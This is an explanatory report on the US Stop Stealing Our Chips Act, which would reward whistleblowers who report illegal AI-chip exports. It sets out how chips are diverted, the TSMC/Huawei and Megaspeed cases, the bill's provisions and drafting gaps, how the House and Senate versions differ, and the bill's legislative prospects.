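# The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act: paying whistleblowers who report illegal exports of AI chips

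## Why do illegal exports of AI chips go undetected?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is a bill in the US Congress that would pay people who report violations of US export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed a revised version in May 2026. A person whose report led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The bill would cover every item under the main export control statute, but it was prompted by the smuggling into China of AI chips, the high-performance processors used to train and run AI models.

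That trade is large, though estimates of its size are rough. In a joint statement of November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations, accused of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, estimates in *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips probably reached China illegally within about two years. Most of those shipments never led to a case.

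### What the law forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law and BIS's regulations prohibit anyone from sending a controlled item abroad without a required license, or from knowingly helping someone else do so. The license requirement still applies after the item leaves the United States, so a reseller in Malaysia needs a US license to ship a controlled server on to China, just as the original exporter would.

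Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The regulations define AI chips by performance thresholds, so they cover any new chip that meets them. Since October 2023, sellers have also needed a license to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery. Some sales that require a license are allowed. Legis1 reported that a House hearing in July 2026 brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remain restricted.

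Until late 2026, these rules let companies buy AI chips for data centers in Southeast Asian countries such as Singapore and Malaysia without a license, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent had headquarters in China or another restricted country. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that closed much of this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a forbidden user or country after a sale to a permitted one. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Sellers already needed licenses for other groups of countries, which include China, Russia and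 much of the Middle East, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule took effect on November 19 and also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. BIS had held since 2009 that using a computer over a network does not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Sellers now need a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will give a Chinese firm more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

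### How a chip goes astray

Diverted chips are usually first sold legally. Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after AI chips, sells its processors to companies that build servers. Its sales staff know the server builder and, at least for big orders, often the intended customer. They may notice when a young company with little money wants thousands of chips. Once the chips have shipped, Nvidia depends largely on what its customers tell it.

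The server builder installs the chips in machines and sells the machines to a distributor or directly to a data center. Its staff hold the purchase orders and delivery addresses, and its support engineers may later get repair requests from unexpected places. These employees are within easy reach of US law because most large server builders are headquartered in the United States. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025), Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, cites an allegation by the short-seller Hindenburg Research that the California company Supermicro supplied millions of dollars of products to a distributor in Russia through another California firm, despite sanctions. He presents this as an example of a violator that BIS could actually fine.

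Distributors who resell chips to foreign buyers see who pays, which can differ from who ordered, and the freight companies they hire see any late change of destination. When a buyer accepts delivery in Singapore and immediately asks for onward shipping, that is a fairly clear warning sign, but only the people handling the order see it.

The violation most often happens at the next stage, with a foreign reseller or data center operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Congress in April 2026 that smugglers often work through shell companies and intermediaries in places with limited enforcement capacity, and asked for more enforcement officers for that reason (*FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter*, 2026). Warehouse workers see the crates leave, and bookkeepers see a customer in China paying for servers that, according to the records, never left Malaysia. These employees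 have the best evidence in the chain, but they work for the violator, outside the United States. Engineers at the final user know exactly which chips they run but have little reason to tell a US agency.

The evidence of illegal exports gets better further down the supply chain, where BIS has less reach. Grunewald notes that neither BIS nor exporters can fully see where chips end up or who ultimately owns them.

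### How BIS learns of violations

License applications are the most regular source of information, showing BIS who wants what and for what stated purpose. BIS learns little from them about smugglers who never apply or who name a false end user. Before November 2026, a sale to a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent on paper generated no application, which is one reason the new country requirements matter for detection as well as control.

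The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also conducts end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer before or after delivery to see whether it is a genuine business and whether the goods are where they should be. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks a critical element of the bureau's work. Each check requires an official on site, usually needs the host government's cooperation, and shows only what is in the building that day.

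Companies sometimes report their own violations, hoping for a lighter penalty. This reveals only the violations that a company has found and decided are safer to admit.

BIS also receives tips from individuals, but it has no reward program of its own. It has encouraged people with export cases to use the program run by the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which can pay for information on money laundering and sanctions violations. According to IAPS, a FinCEN award requires action by the Treasury or Justice Department, so the informant gets nothing if BIS alone imposes a civil penalty. Some people report without any prospect of payment. For example, an anonymous tip led Singaporean police to arrest three people in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

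Much of the other evidence of smuggling comes from outsiders. Journalists who interviewed smugglers, read procurement records and visited warehouses documented three cases in 2024. By Grunewald's count, these cases together involved nearly 10,000 H100s worth about $230 million. Such reporting is slow, and it generally describes shipments that have already arrived.

BIS has had few people to follow up on what it learns. In June 2025, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the whole agency had a budget of $191 million. The budget has since grown to $235 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million, which would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 57 more staff for leads and prosecutions, and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Senate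 Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill would provide $414.2 million.

BIS has few officers abroad for a worldwide trade, though counts of them conflict. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that questioned BIS's enforcement chief in February 2026, said only 11 were conducting checks overseas and also blamed outdated computer systems (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a later analysis of the 2027 request, gives a starting figure of 25, which may include recent hires or posts that BIS has yet to fill. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit was overburdened.

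### What violators risk

Penalties deter violations, and under the bill they would also set the size of a whistleblower's award. The Export Control Reform Act caps the civil fine for each violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. The second limit matters more for AI chips, since a $100 million shipment exposes the seller to a fine of up to $200 million. Criminal penalties under the act run up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful.

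BIS does not have to meet that standard in a civil case and can fine a company that broke the rules unwittingly. But Grunewald writes that it is reportedly reluctant to do so without evidence that the company had "knowledge" of the violation. The regulations define the term broadly, to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. Someone still has to show what the company's people saw and chose to ignore. Shipping records seldom show this, though internal emails or testimony from an employee who was present might. A seller that asks its customers few questions therefore runs less risk than the maximum fine suggests.

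The administration has been raising penalties. The Commerce and Justice Departments claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export control cases compared with the Biden years. According to Lokmat Times, David Peters, who leads enforcement at BIS, told the February 2026 hearing that fines could start at four times the value of the transaction. He also warned against scaring companies out of disclosing their own violations. Meanwhile, the government has cut back on training and outreach to exporters, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

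### TSMC and Huawei

The largest known failure involved the manufacture of chips rather than their resale. In 2019, BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, uses US technology in its factories, so it needs a license to make advanced chips for Huawei. Huawei evaded this requirement by ordering through front companies.

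In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart to study them, examined one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found that TSMC appeared to have made the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US government. IAPS estimates that more than 2.9 million dies had shipped by then, enough for over a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use two each. China's own factories could not have supplied nearly as many at the time.

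TechInsights' discovery and TSMC's report to the authorities are well established, but the quantity is an estimate. The people at Huawei and its front companies who arranged the orders plainly knew who the customer was, and none of them is known to have told BIS. It is much less clear what TSMC's staff knew or should have worked out from the designs. Grunewald says only that TSMC "likely" violated US law. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion.

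None of BIS's routine channels was well suited to catching this. No license application named Huawei, and an inspector at the front company's office would have found no factory. The November 2026 rule addresses part of the problem by narrowing the ways chip designers in certain countries can show a manufacturer that their product is not a controlled AI chip.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that runs data centers, became the subject of a public scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Questions about Megaspeed and export controls predate the scandal, and Alice Huang was the company's chief executive when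 US investigators interviewed her in 2025.

In November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred unlicensed sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership passed from Alice Huang's holding entity to a newly formed Singaporean one. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no record of running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts this history, drawing on the New York Times. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) adds that suppliers needed no license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

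Alibaba's involvement does not by itself prove a violation, because renting out chips to a Chinese customer was legal until the November 2026 rule. It would have been illegal to send the chips to China without a license, or to sell them without one to a company that was really Chinese.

The official account comes from the joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity; the departments mention no informant. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. That first visit came about nineteen months after Megaspeed's change of ownership, and BIS did not add the company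 to the Entity List until November 2026, three years after the change.

Several more serious claims remain allegations. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, claiming permission from Kessler, and that the inquiry then stalled (summarized in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026)). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". As of December 1, 2026, there were no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Even the Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told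 reporters that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to take a census of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Singapore is still running its own investigation.

Megaspeed also reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped supplying it. McGuire names Aivres as one possible source. Aivres is the US affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, and it can buy AI chips inside the United States without a license. If Aivres was a source, staff at a US company handled orders for a buyer that Nvidia had already refused to supply. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for his customers' sales. Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had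 gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number.

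## How would a report become a reward?

Before passing the bill, the Senate replaced its entire text with Rounds's floor amendment, the U.S. Senate's *SA 5445* (2026). The version sent to the House, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act. The section would assign its duties to the Secretary of Commerce, who would presumably delegate most of them to BIS. No court or agency has interpreted the wording, and several clauses are ambiguous.

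### Who could claim

A whistleblower is any individual, or two or more individuals acting together, who gives Commerce information about a possible violation. Whistleblowers can be citizens of any country, which matters because many of the best witnesses to chip smuggling work abroad. Companies do not qualify, so TechInsights could not have claimed an award for its discovery about Huawei's processor, though one of its analysts perhaps could have by going to Commerce directly.

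Federal employees cannot claim a reward for reports they make as part of their duties. The bill also excludes individuals on three government lists: the Treasury Department's list of people whose assets the United States has blocked, BIS's list of people who have lost their export privileges, and the Entity List. These exclusions apply to the individuals listed and do not appear to cover employees of a listed company. An engineer at Huawei or Megaspeed could still claim a reward.

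### Original information

Whistleblowers can receive an award only for "original information", which must come from their own knowledge or analysis. A researcher who matched customs records with company filings might therefore qualify without having worked for anyone involved. The information cannot come exclusively from news reports, court or administrative hearings, or government reports and investigations, unless the whistleblower was the source of the allegation.

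The information must also be something Commerce doesn't already know from another source, so only the first person to report a fact can qualify for a reward for it. In the Megaspeed case, which Commerce began investigating in 2024, a later whistleblower would have to provide something new, such as internal emails about who the real buyer was.

This condition could be harsh on employees who report internally first. Suppose an employee tells her company about an illegal sale, and the company discloses it to BIS before she does. On a literal reading she gets nothing, because Commerce already knows the facts from someone else, and the exception for people who were themselves the source covers only news reports and official proceedings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) avoids this result by accepting information that Commerce already has if the whistleblower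 was its original source.

Finally, the person must come forward before Commerce or "any other government official" asks. That phrase is not limited to American officials, so an employee who waits until the Singaporean police ask questions might be too late.

### Filing a report

Commerce would have 120 days after enactment to set up the program and create a secure online portal or adapt an existing one. People could use the portal to report shipments that have not yet left as well as past ones. They could also report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but Commerce could require them to identify themselves before it pays. The bill describes anonymous filing as an alternative to the portal, so the portal might require a name.

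To earn an award, a whistleblower must submit the information under penalty of perjury. It is unclear how someone could do this anonymously. Commerce could let a lawyer hold the signed declaration, as the SEC program does, but the bill contains no procedure for it.

Commerce would have 60 days from receiving a report to decide whether it is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. Officials could not set aside a credible report because the violation was minor or their agents were busy, which may strain an already overburdened enforcement unit. They would have to pursue the investigation "with urgency" and finish it in "a reasonable amount of time". The bill sets no consequence for missing any of these deadlines.

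Commerce must update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. It may leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, including whether one exists, so an update might contain very little. If someone has filed multiple reports that Commerce did not find credible, it may bar them from reporting again without having to show that they acted in bad faith.

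### The size of an award

If the information leads to a fine under the export control act, Commerce may pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the amount it collects. Commerce sets the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, but the bill does not specify how much weight each factor gets.

A distributor that illegally ships $100 million worth of chips to China faces a maximum civil fine of $200 million. If BIS imposes that fine and collects all of it, the award is between $20 million and $60 million. If BIS collects nothing, there is no award. If BIS can collect only $10 million of the fine, the award is between $1 million and $3 million, and two people who reported jointly would each receive half, or $500,000 to $1.5 million.

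The bill has no rule for people who report separately on the same case. The 10 and 30 percent limits apply "in total", so these whistleblowers would presumably share one award.

Commerce could also decline to pay, because the bill provides only that it "may" issue an award. The 10 percent minimum applies only if it does, and there is no right of appeal. A whistleblower could try to challenge a refusal under the general law on agency decisions, but a court would have few standards for judging it. A law firm that represents whistleblowers complains in whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) that people who report export violations may lack a "dedicated, mandatory reward program". The Senate's version would create a dedicated program but leave awards to Commerce's discretion.

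The program may also fail to reward tips that lead only to seized property. Its stated purpose includes rewarding information that leads to forfeiture, for example of smuggled servers, but the award provisions require a fine and calculate the payment only on that fine. If agents seized $100 million worth of servers from a shell company that never paid a fine, the person who tipped them off would apparently receive nothing. This could happen often, since the goods may be a shell company's only asset.

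### Insiders who cannot collect

Some people cannot receive an award because their work involves finding violations:

- officers, directors, trustees and partners of an entity that handles a company's internal processes for legal violations
- employees of an entity that conducts compliance work or internal audits for the company
- employees of public accounting firms who learned the facts on certain work that securities law requires

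Rules like these are meant to make compliance staff fix problems inside the company before they seek a reward. But compliance staff are also some of the best witnesses. The lawyers at whistleblower.law put them first in their list of insiders who may hold records of diversion. It is unclear how many of them the bill would exclude, because "an entity that conducts compliance" fits an outside contractor better than a server maker's own export control office.

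Excluded insiders can still collect if they reasonably believed that telling Commerce was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", or that the company was obstructing an investigation. They can also collect once 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. Other employees do not have to report internally.

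The exception for financial harm suits securities fraud better than smuggling, because an illegal chip sale may be very profitable for the company while harming national security. A compliance officer who learns of a shipment due next week might therefore be unable to use the exception, and the chips would be gone before a 120-day wait ended. The bill does not specify whether the officer must wait 120 days before reporting to Commerce or whether only the payment must wait. If only the payment must wait, the officer could tell a supervisor and Commerce on the same day, and the rule would rarely delay an award because few investigations would produce a fine within four months.

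The bill also denies awards for information that a person obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law. Breaking a foreign law does not count, so an employee in China who violated Chinese secrecy rules could still be paid, though they might face punishment at home. The bill does not expressly exclude people who took part in the smuggling, but the rule on illegally obtained information might disqualify some of them.

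The three exceptions apply to this clause too. Read literally, they would let someone who stole company files become eligible by telling a supervisor and waiting 120 days, which the Senate probably did not intend.

### Protection from retaliation

An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower for lawfully reporting a violation to the employer, to law enforcement or to Commerce. The same protection covers people who testify or help in an investigation that follows. Anyone who knowingly reports false information loses this protection.

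Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue in federal district court. If they win, they get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and their legal costs. For example, an engineer earning $200,000 a year who won eighteen months after being fired would receive $600,000 in back pay, before interest.

The bill's time limits for suing over retaliation are awkwardly drafted. It bars suits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts, and sets an absolute limit of ten years. If the earlier of the first two deadlines applied, every suit would be barred after six years and the ten-year limit would have no effect, so the Senate presumably meant the later one.

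A more serious gap affects people who tell only their employer. The bill prohibits retaliation for internal reports, but it protects only a "whistleblower", which it defines as someone who has given information to Commerce. The Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a case about the law that created the SEC program. Digital Realty fired Paul Somers after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The court held that he could not sue under that law because he did not meet its definition of a whistleblower.

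Courts could well read the Senate's bill the same way. Compliance staff would be the most exposed, since they may have to report internally and wait 120 days to become eligible for an award. They could protect themselves by telling Commerce at once, but they might then lose the award. The House bill removes this problem by protecting people who report internally, whether or not they have also told Commerce.

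Foreign employees may get little from these protections. Non-citizens can receive awards, but the bill does not expressly apply the ban on retaliation to workplaces abroad, and US courts generally presume that federal laws apply only within the United States. If a Malaysian reseller fired a warehouse worker in Malaysia for reporting it, the worker would probably have no case in a US court.

### Keeping the whistleblower's name secret

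Commerce officials may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal who a whistleblower is, and members of the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. But officials must reveal the information if the law entitles a defendant to it in a public proceeding. The Attorney General may also present it to a grand jury, or share it with potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation.

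Commerce may share a whistleblower's information with other federal agencies, regulators and foreign law enforcement when it considers this necessary to enforce export controls. American recipients must follow the same confidentiality rules as Commerce, but foreign law enforcement need only give assurances that the Secretary finds appropriate. A few details might identify an employee of a small reseller in Southeast Asia, who may find this the most worrying provision in the bill.

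### The Accountability Fund

Awards would come from the Export Compliance Accountability Fund, a new Treasury account. If a Commerce case began because of a whistleblower's original information, or depends on it, the whole fine would go into the fund. Commerce could spend the money without further approval from Congress. It could pay awards, investigate whistleblower reports, train staff in confidentiality, and maintain records and the portal. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could use the money to enforce export controls in general.

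Suppose that, in the example above, BIS collects the full $200 million and Commerce awards the whistleblower 20 percent, or $40 million. The remaining $160 million equals about two-thirds of BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. But at the end of each fiscal year, any money left beyond the estimated cost of outstanding awards goes to the Treasury's general fund. If BIS collected the fine in September, the last month of the fiscal year, it would have only weeks to spend the surplus.

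BIS would have to cover the program's costs from its regular budget until the first fines came in. It would have to pay for publicizing the program from that budget even after the fund had money.

### Fines from criminal cases

Most fines from federal criminal convictions go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for compensation and services for victims. The Senate's bill contains two conflicting clauses on this fund. One keeps any money due to the Crime Victims Fund out of the Accountability Fund. The other amends the law on the Crime Victims Fund to exempt money due to the Accountability Fund. Because each fund excludes money due to the other, the clauses don't settle which one should receive a criminal fine.

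Criminal fines would probably stay with the Crime Victims Fund. The exemption dates from the introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In 2026 the Senate added the other clause, apparently to protect victims' money, and left the exemption in place. The Accountability Fund also takes in only fines that the Secretary collects in cases the Secretary brought, whereas the Justice Department prosecutes crimes.

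Criminal fines might also count toward an award, because the bill bases awards on fines under the export control act, which provides for both criminal and civil fines. A criminal fine of $1 million could then lead to an award of $100,000 to $300,000, but Commerce would have to pay it with money from other cases. Fines under other laws, such as the general smuggling and conspiracy statutes, would not count even if the same report led to them.

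### How the versions differ

The Senate's changes gave Commerce more time and tightened the conditions for whistleblowers. Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, sponsored the House version. His June 2026 update, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is a proposed amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law.

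| | Introduced in the Senate, April 2025 | Passed by the Senate, May 2026 | Kean's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "A reasonable amount of time" | Same as the Senate's |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
| Penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
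| Lists whose members cannot claim | Treasury's blocked persons | Treasury's blocked persons, Denied Persons List, Entity List | Treasury's blocked persons, Denied Persons List |
| Forfeitures in the program's purpose | No | Yes | Yes, if the fund gains money |
| Money the fund keeps at year's end | None | Estimated outstanding awards | $100 million or pending awards, whichever is greater |
| Payment of awards | Optional | Optional | Mandatory for fines above $1 million |

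Kean's amendment differs in some details from the bill he introduced in November 2025. It no longer excludes people on the Entity List, it lets Commerce consider additional factors when setting awards, and it expressly allows Commerce to issue regulations for the program. These changes may come from an amendment that the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted in April, which appears in its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

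The House version is better for whistleblowers in large cases. Commerce would have to pay them, and employers could not impede their contact with Commerce. Reports about violations from before the law took effect would expressly qualify, as long as the person reported afterwards. The Senate version is more generous in small cases. A $900,000 fine could earn a whistleblower up to $270,000 under the Senate version and nothing under the House version. The House version also lets Commerce pay awards when another federal agency brings a related case, but it still bases them on fines under the export control act. Like the Senate version, it sets no percentage for forfeited property and gives whistleblowers no right of appeal.

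## Who supports the bill, and how far has it got?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has passed the Senate and cleared a House committee, but as of early December 2026 it is not law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The bill has supporters in both parties and almost no visible opponents, but it faces difficulty because congressional leaders and most advocates of tighter export controls have put other chip bills first.

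### Thirteen months in the Senate

Rounds and Warner introduced the bill as S. 1473 on April 10, 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On July 10, 2025, Rounds and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, also persuaded the Senate Appropriations Committee to urge, but not require, BIS to reward people who report illegal exports of advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Their amendment also called on the Commerce Department to report on who would qualify, how officials would decide on rewards and how much money the program would need.

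The Banking Committee never voted on S. 1473. On May 20, 2026, the Senate removed the bill from the committee and passed it, both by unanimous consent, according to the U.S. Senate's list of actions on the bill. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, offered the replacement text on Rounds's behalf, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026).

Under unanimous consent, the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and the bill passes without a vote if nobody does. Most senators are usually absent, but party leaders normally check with every office beforehand, so a senator who strongly disliked the bill had a chance to stop it. A chip maker or the White House would have needed to find only one senator willing to object. The lack of any objection is fairly good evidence that nobody with influence was determined to block the bill.

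Both sponsors announced that the bill had passed the Senate "unanimously", which is accurate but does not mean that 100 senators favored it or had read it. The sponsors' offices seem to have missed a change in the text. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Sen. Mike Rounds' office, and *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), both describe updates to whistleblowers every 30 days. The 2025 version required this, but the Senate had just changed the interval to 90 days.

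### Waiting in the House

Kean and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 6322, on November 28, 2025. Their first cosponsors included the two leaders of the House Select Committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi. Lisa McClain also signed on. She chairs the House Republican Conference, which makes her part of the party leadership that controls the House schedule. At least seven more members joined later, three of them Democrats.

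The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026. The margin was not exceptional, since ten of the 22 measures the committee took up that day passed without a vote against. Other export bills divided the members, who split 25–19, for example, on whether to let the State, Defense and Energy Departments propose their own export rules.

The House received S. 1473 from the Senate on May 21 and held it "at the desk", which means that leaders did not send it to a committee and could bring it straight to a vote. Neither bill had reached the House floor by late June, and there is no sign that either has since.

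Kean also tried to attach his bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed a defense policy bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of smaller bills compete for a place in it. The House text he proposed on June 18 would have added the whole whistleblower program. A separate proposal from the end of June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would create a similar program at the State Department for exports of defense goods.

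Filing an amendment is only a request for a vote, and the Rules Committee turns down many of these requests. The House had passed its NDAA by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*), but it is unclear whether Kean's amendment got a vote or became part of the NDAA.

### What supporters say

Supporters of the bill most often argue that the government knows too little about what happens to controlled goods. Warner said in his office's *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025) that violations too often go "unreported and undetected". Krishnamoorthi hopes that whistleblowers will reveal facts that the government misses. IAPS, whose researcher Erich Grunewald proposed a whistleblower program in 2025, makes the same case in more detail.

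FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors tougher policy toward China, endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote. Its *Action Alert* (2026) predicted that rewards would "dramatically expand" BIS's ability to detect smuggling networks. The alert supported fifteen bills and gave this one two sentences. As evidence that China is evading existing controls, it cited an indictment that the Justice Department unsealed in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to smuggle more than $2.5 billion worth of AI servers.

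Other supporters cite competition with China. Rounds calls the smuggling a grave national security concern because China intends to use AI systems built with the chips for military purposes and surveillance. His office and Warner's cite reporting that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each carried out transactions worth more than $100 million. Moolenaar said in *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., 2025) that whoever has "more and better chips" will largely determine who wins the AI race. He also said that people who expose smuggling deserve legal protection from retaliation.

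Kean expects the program to prevent some violations, since companies may be more careful if any employee could report them. Johnson also has a local interest. When the House bill came out, she pointed out that Texas Instruments, one of the world's largest chip companies, is based in her district. McClain and Josh Harder, a California Democrat, spoke more generally about protecting America's technological lead.

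The sponsors also present the program as cheap, because fines would pay for the awards and the bill appropriates no new money. None of their announcements includes an estimate of how many useful reports the program would bring in.

Law firms that represent whistleblowers, such as the one behind whistleblower.law, also want the bill to pass. They typically take a share of their clients' awards, so they would gain from a new program.

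### Who opposes it

No chip maker, trade association or group of export lawyers appears to have publicly opposed the bill, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House appears to have taken a position on it. The only recorded vote against it was in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's summary does not name the member who cast it, and nobody seems to have explained the vote publicly.

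The companies' silence on the bill is hard to interpret. They may see little to fear in it, or they may be focusing on fighting proposals that would cost them more. They might still start lobbying if the bill neared a final vote, particularly over Kean's version, which would make awards mandatory in large cases.

### The chip bills ahead of it

Three other bills have taken most of Congress's attention:

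- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including Dutch and Japanese machines, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

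By July 2026, all three were heading for the NDAA. An article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Tech* (2026), said that Senate leaders would put them in the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by senior senators. It also reported significant opposition to all three from the tech industry.

Even advocates who supported the whistleblower bill ranked it lower. In June, FDD Action organized a letter from more than 20 experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups, asking Congress to include five measures in the NDAA. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) lists them as these three bills, a bill to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips, and one to penalize companies that copy American AI models. The letter left out the whistleblower bill, which FDD Action had endorsed two months earlier.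 Moolenaar had given the bill more prominence in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* listed it as one of three notable bills from that day's session.

Two less prominent bills would make whistleblower rewards more valuable. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved both by 44 votes to 0. One would raise the main limit on civil fines from two to four times the value of the transaction. For an illegal shipment worth $100 million, the maximum fine would double to $400 million, and the whistleblower could receive between $40 million and $120 million. The other would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case, so older evidence could still lead to a fine.

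### What the Nvidia hearings changed

The Megaspeed affair made export-control bills harder to oppose. In 2025, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's NDAA. As late as August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. Three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to include them anyway. One group, American Compass, noted that the Chip Security Act had passed the Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0.

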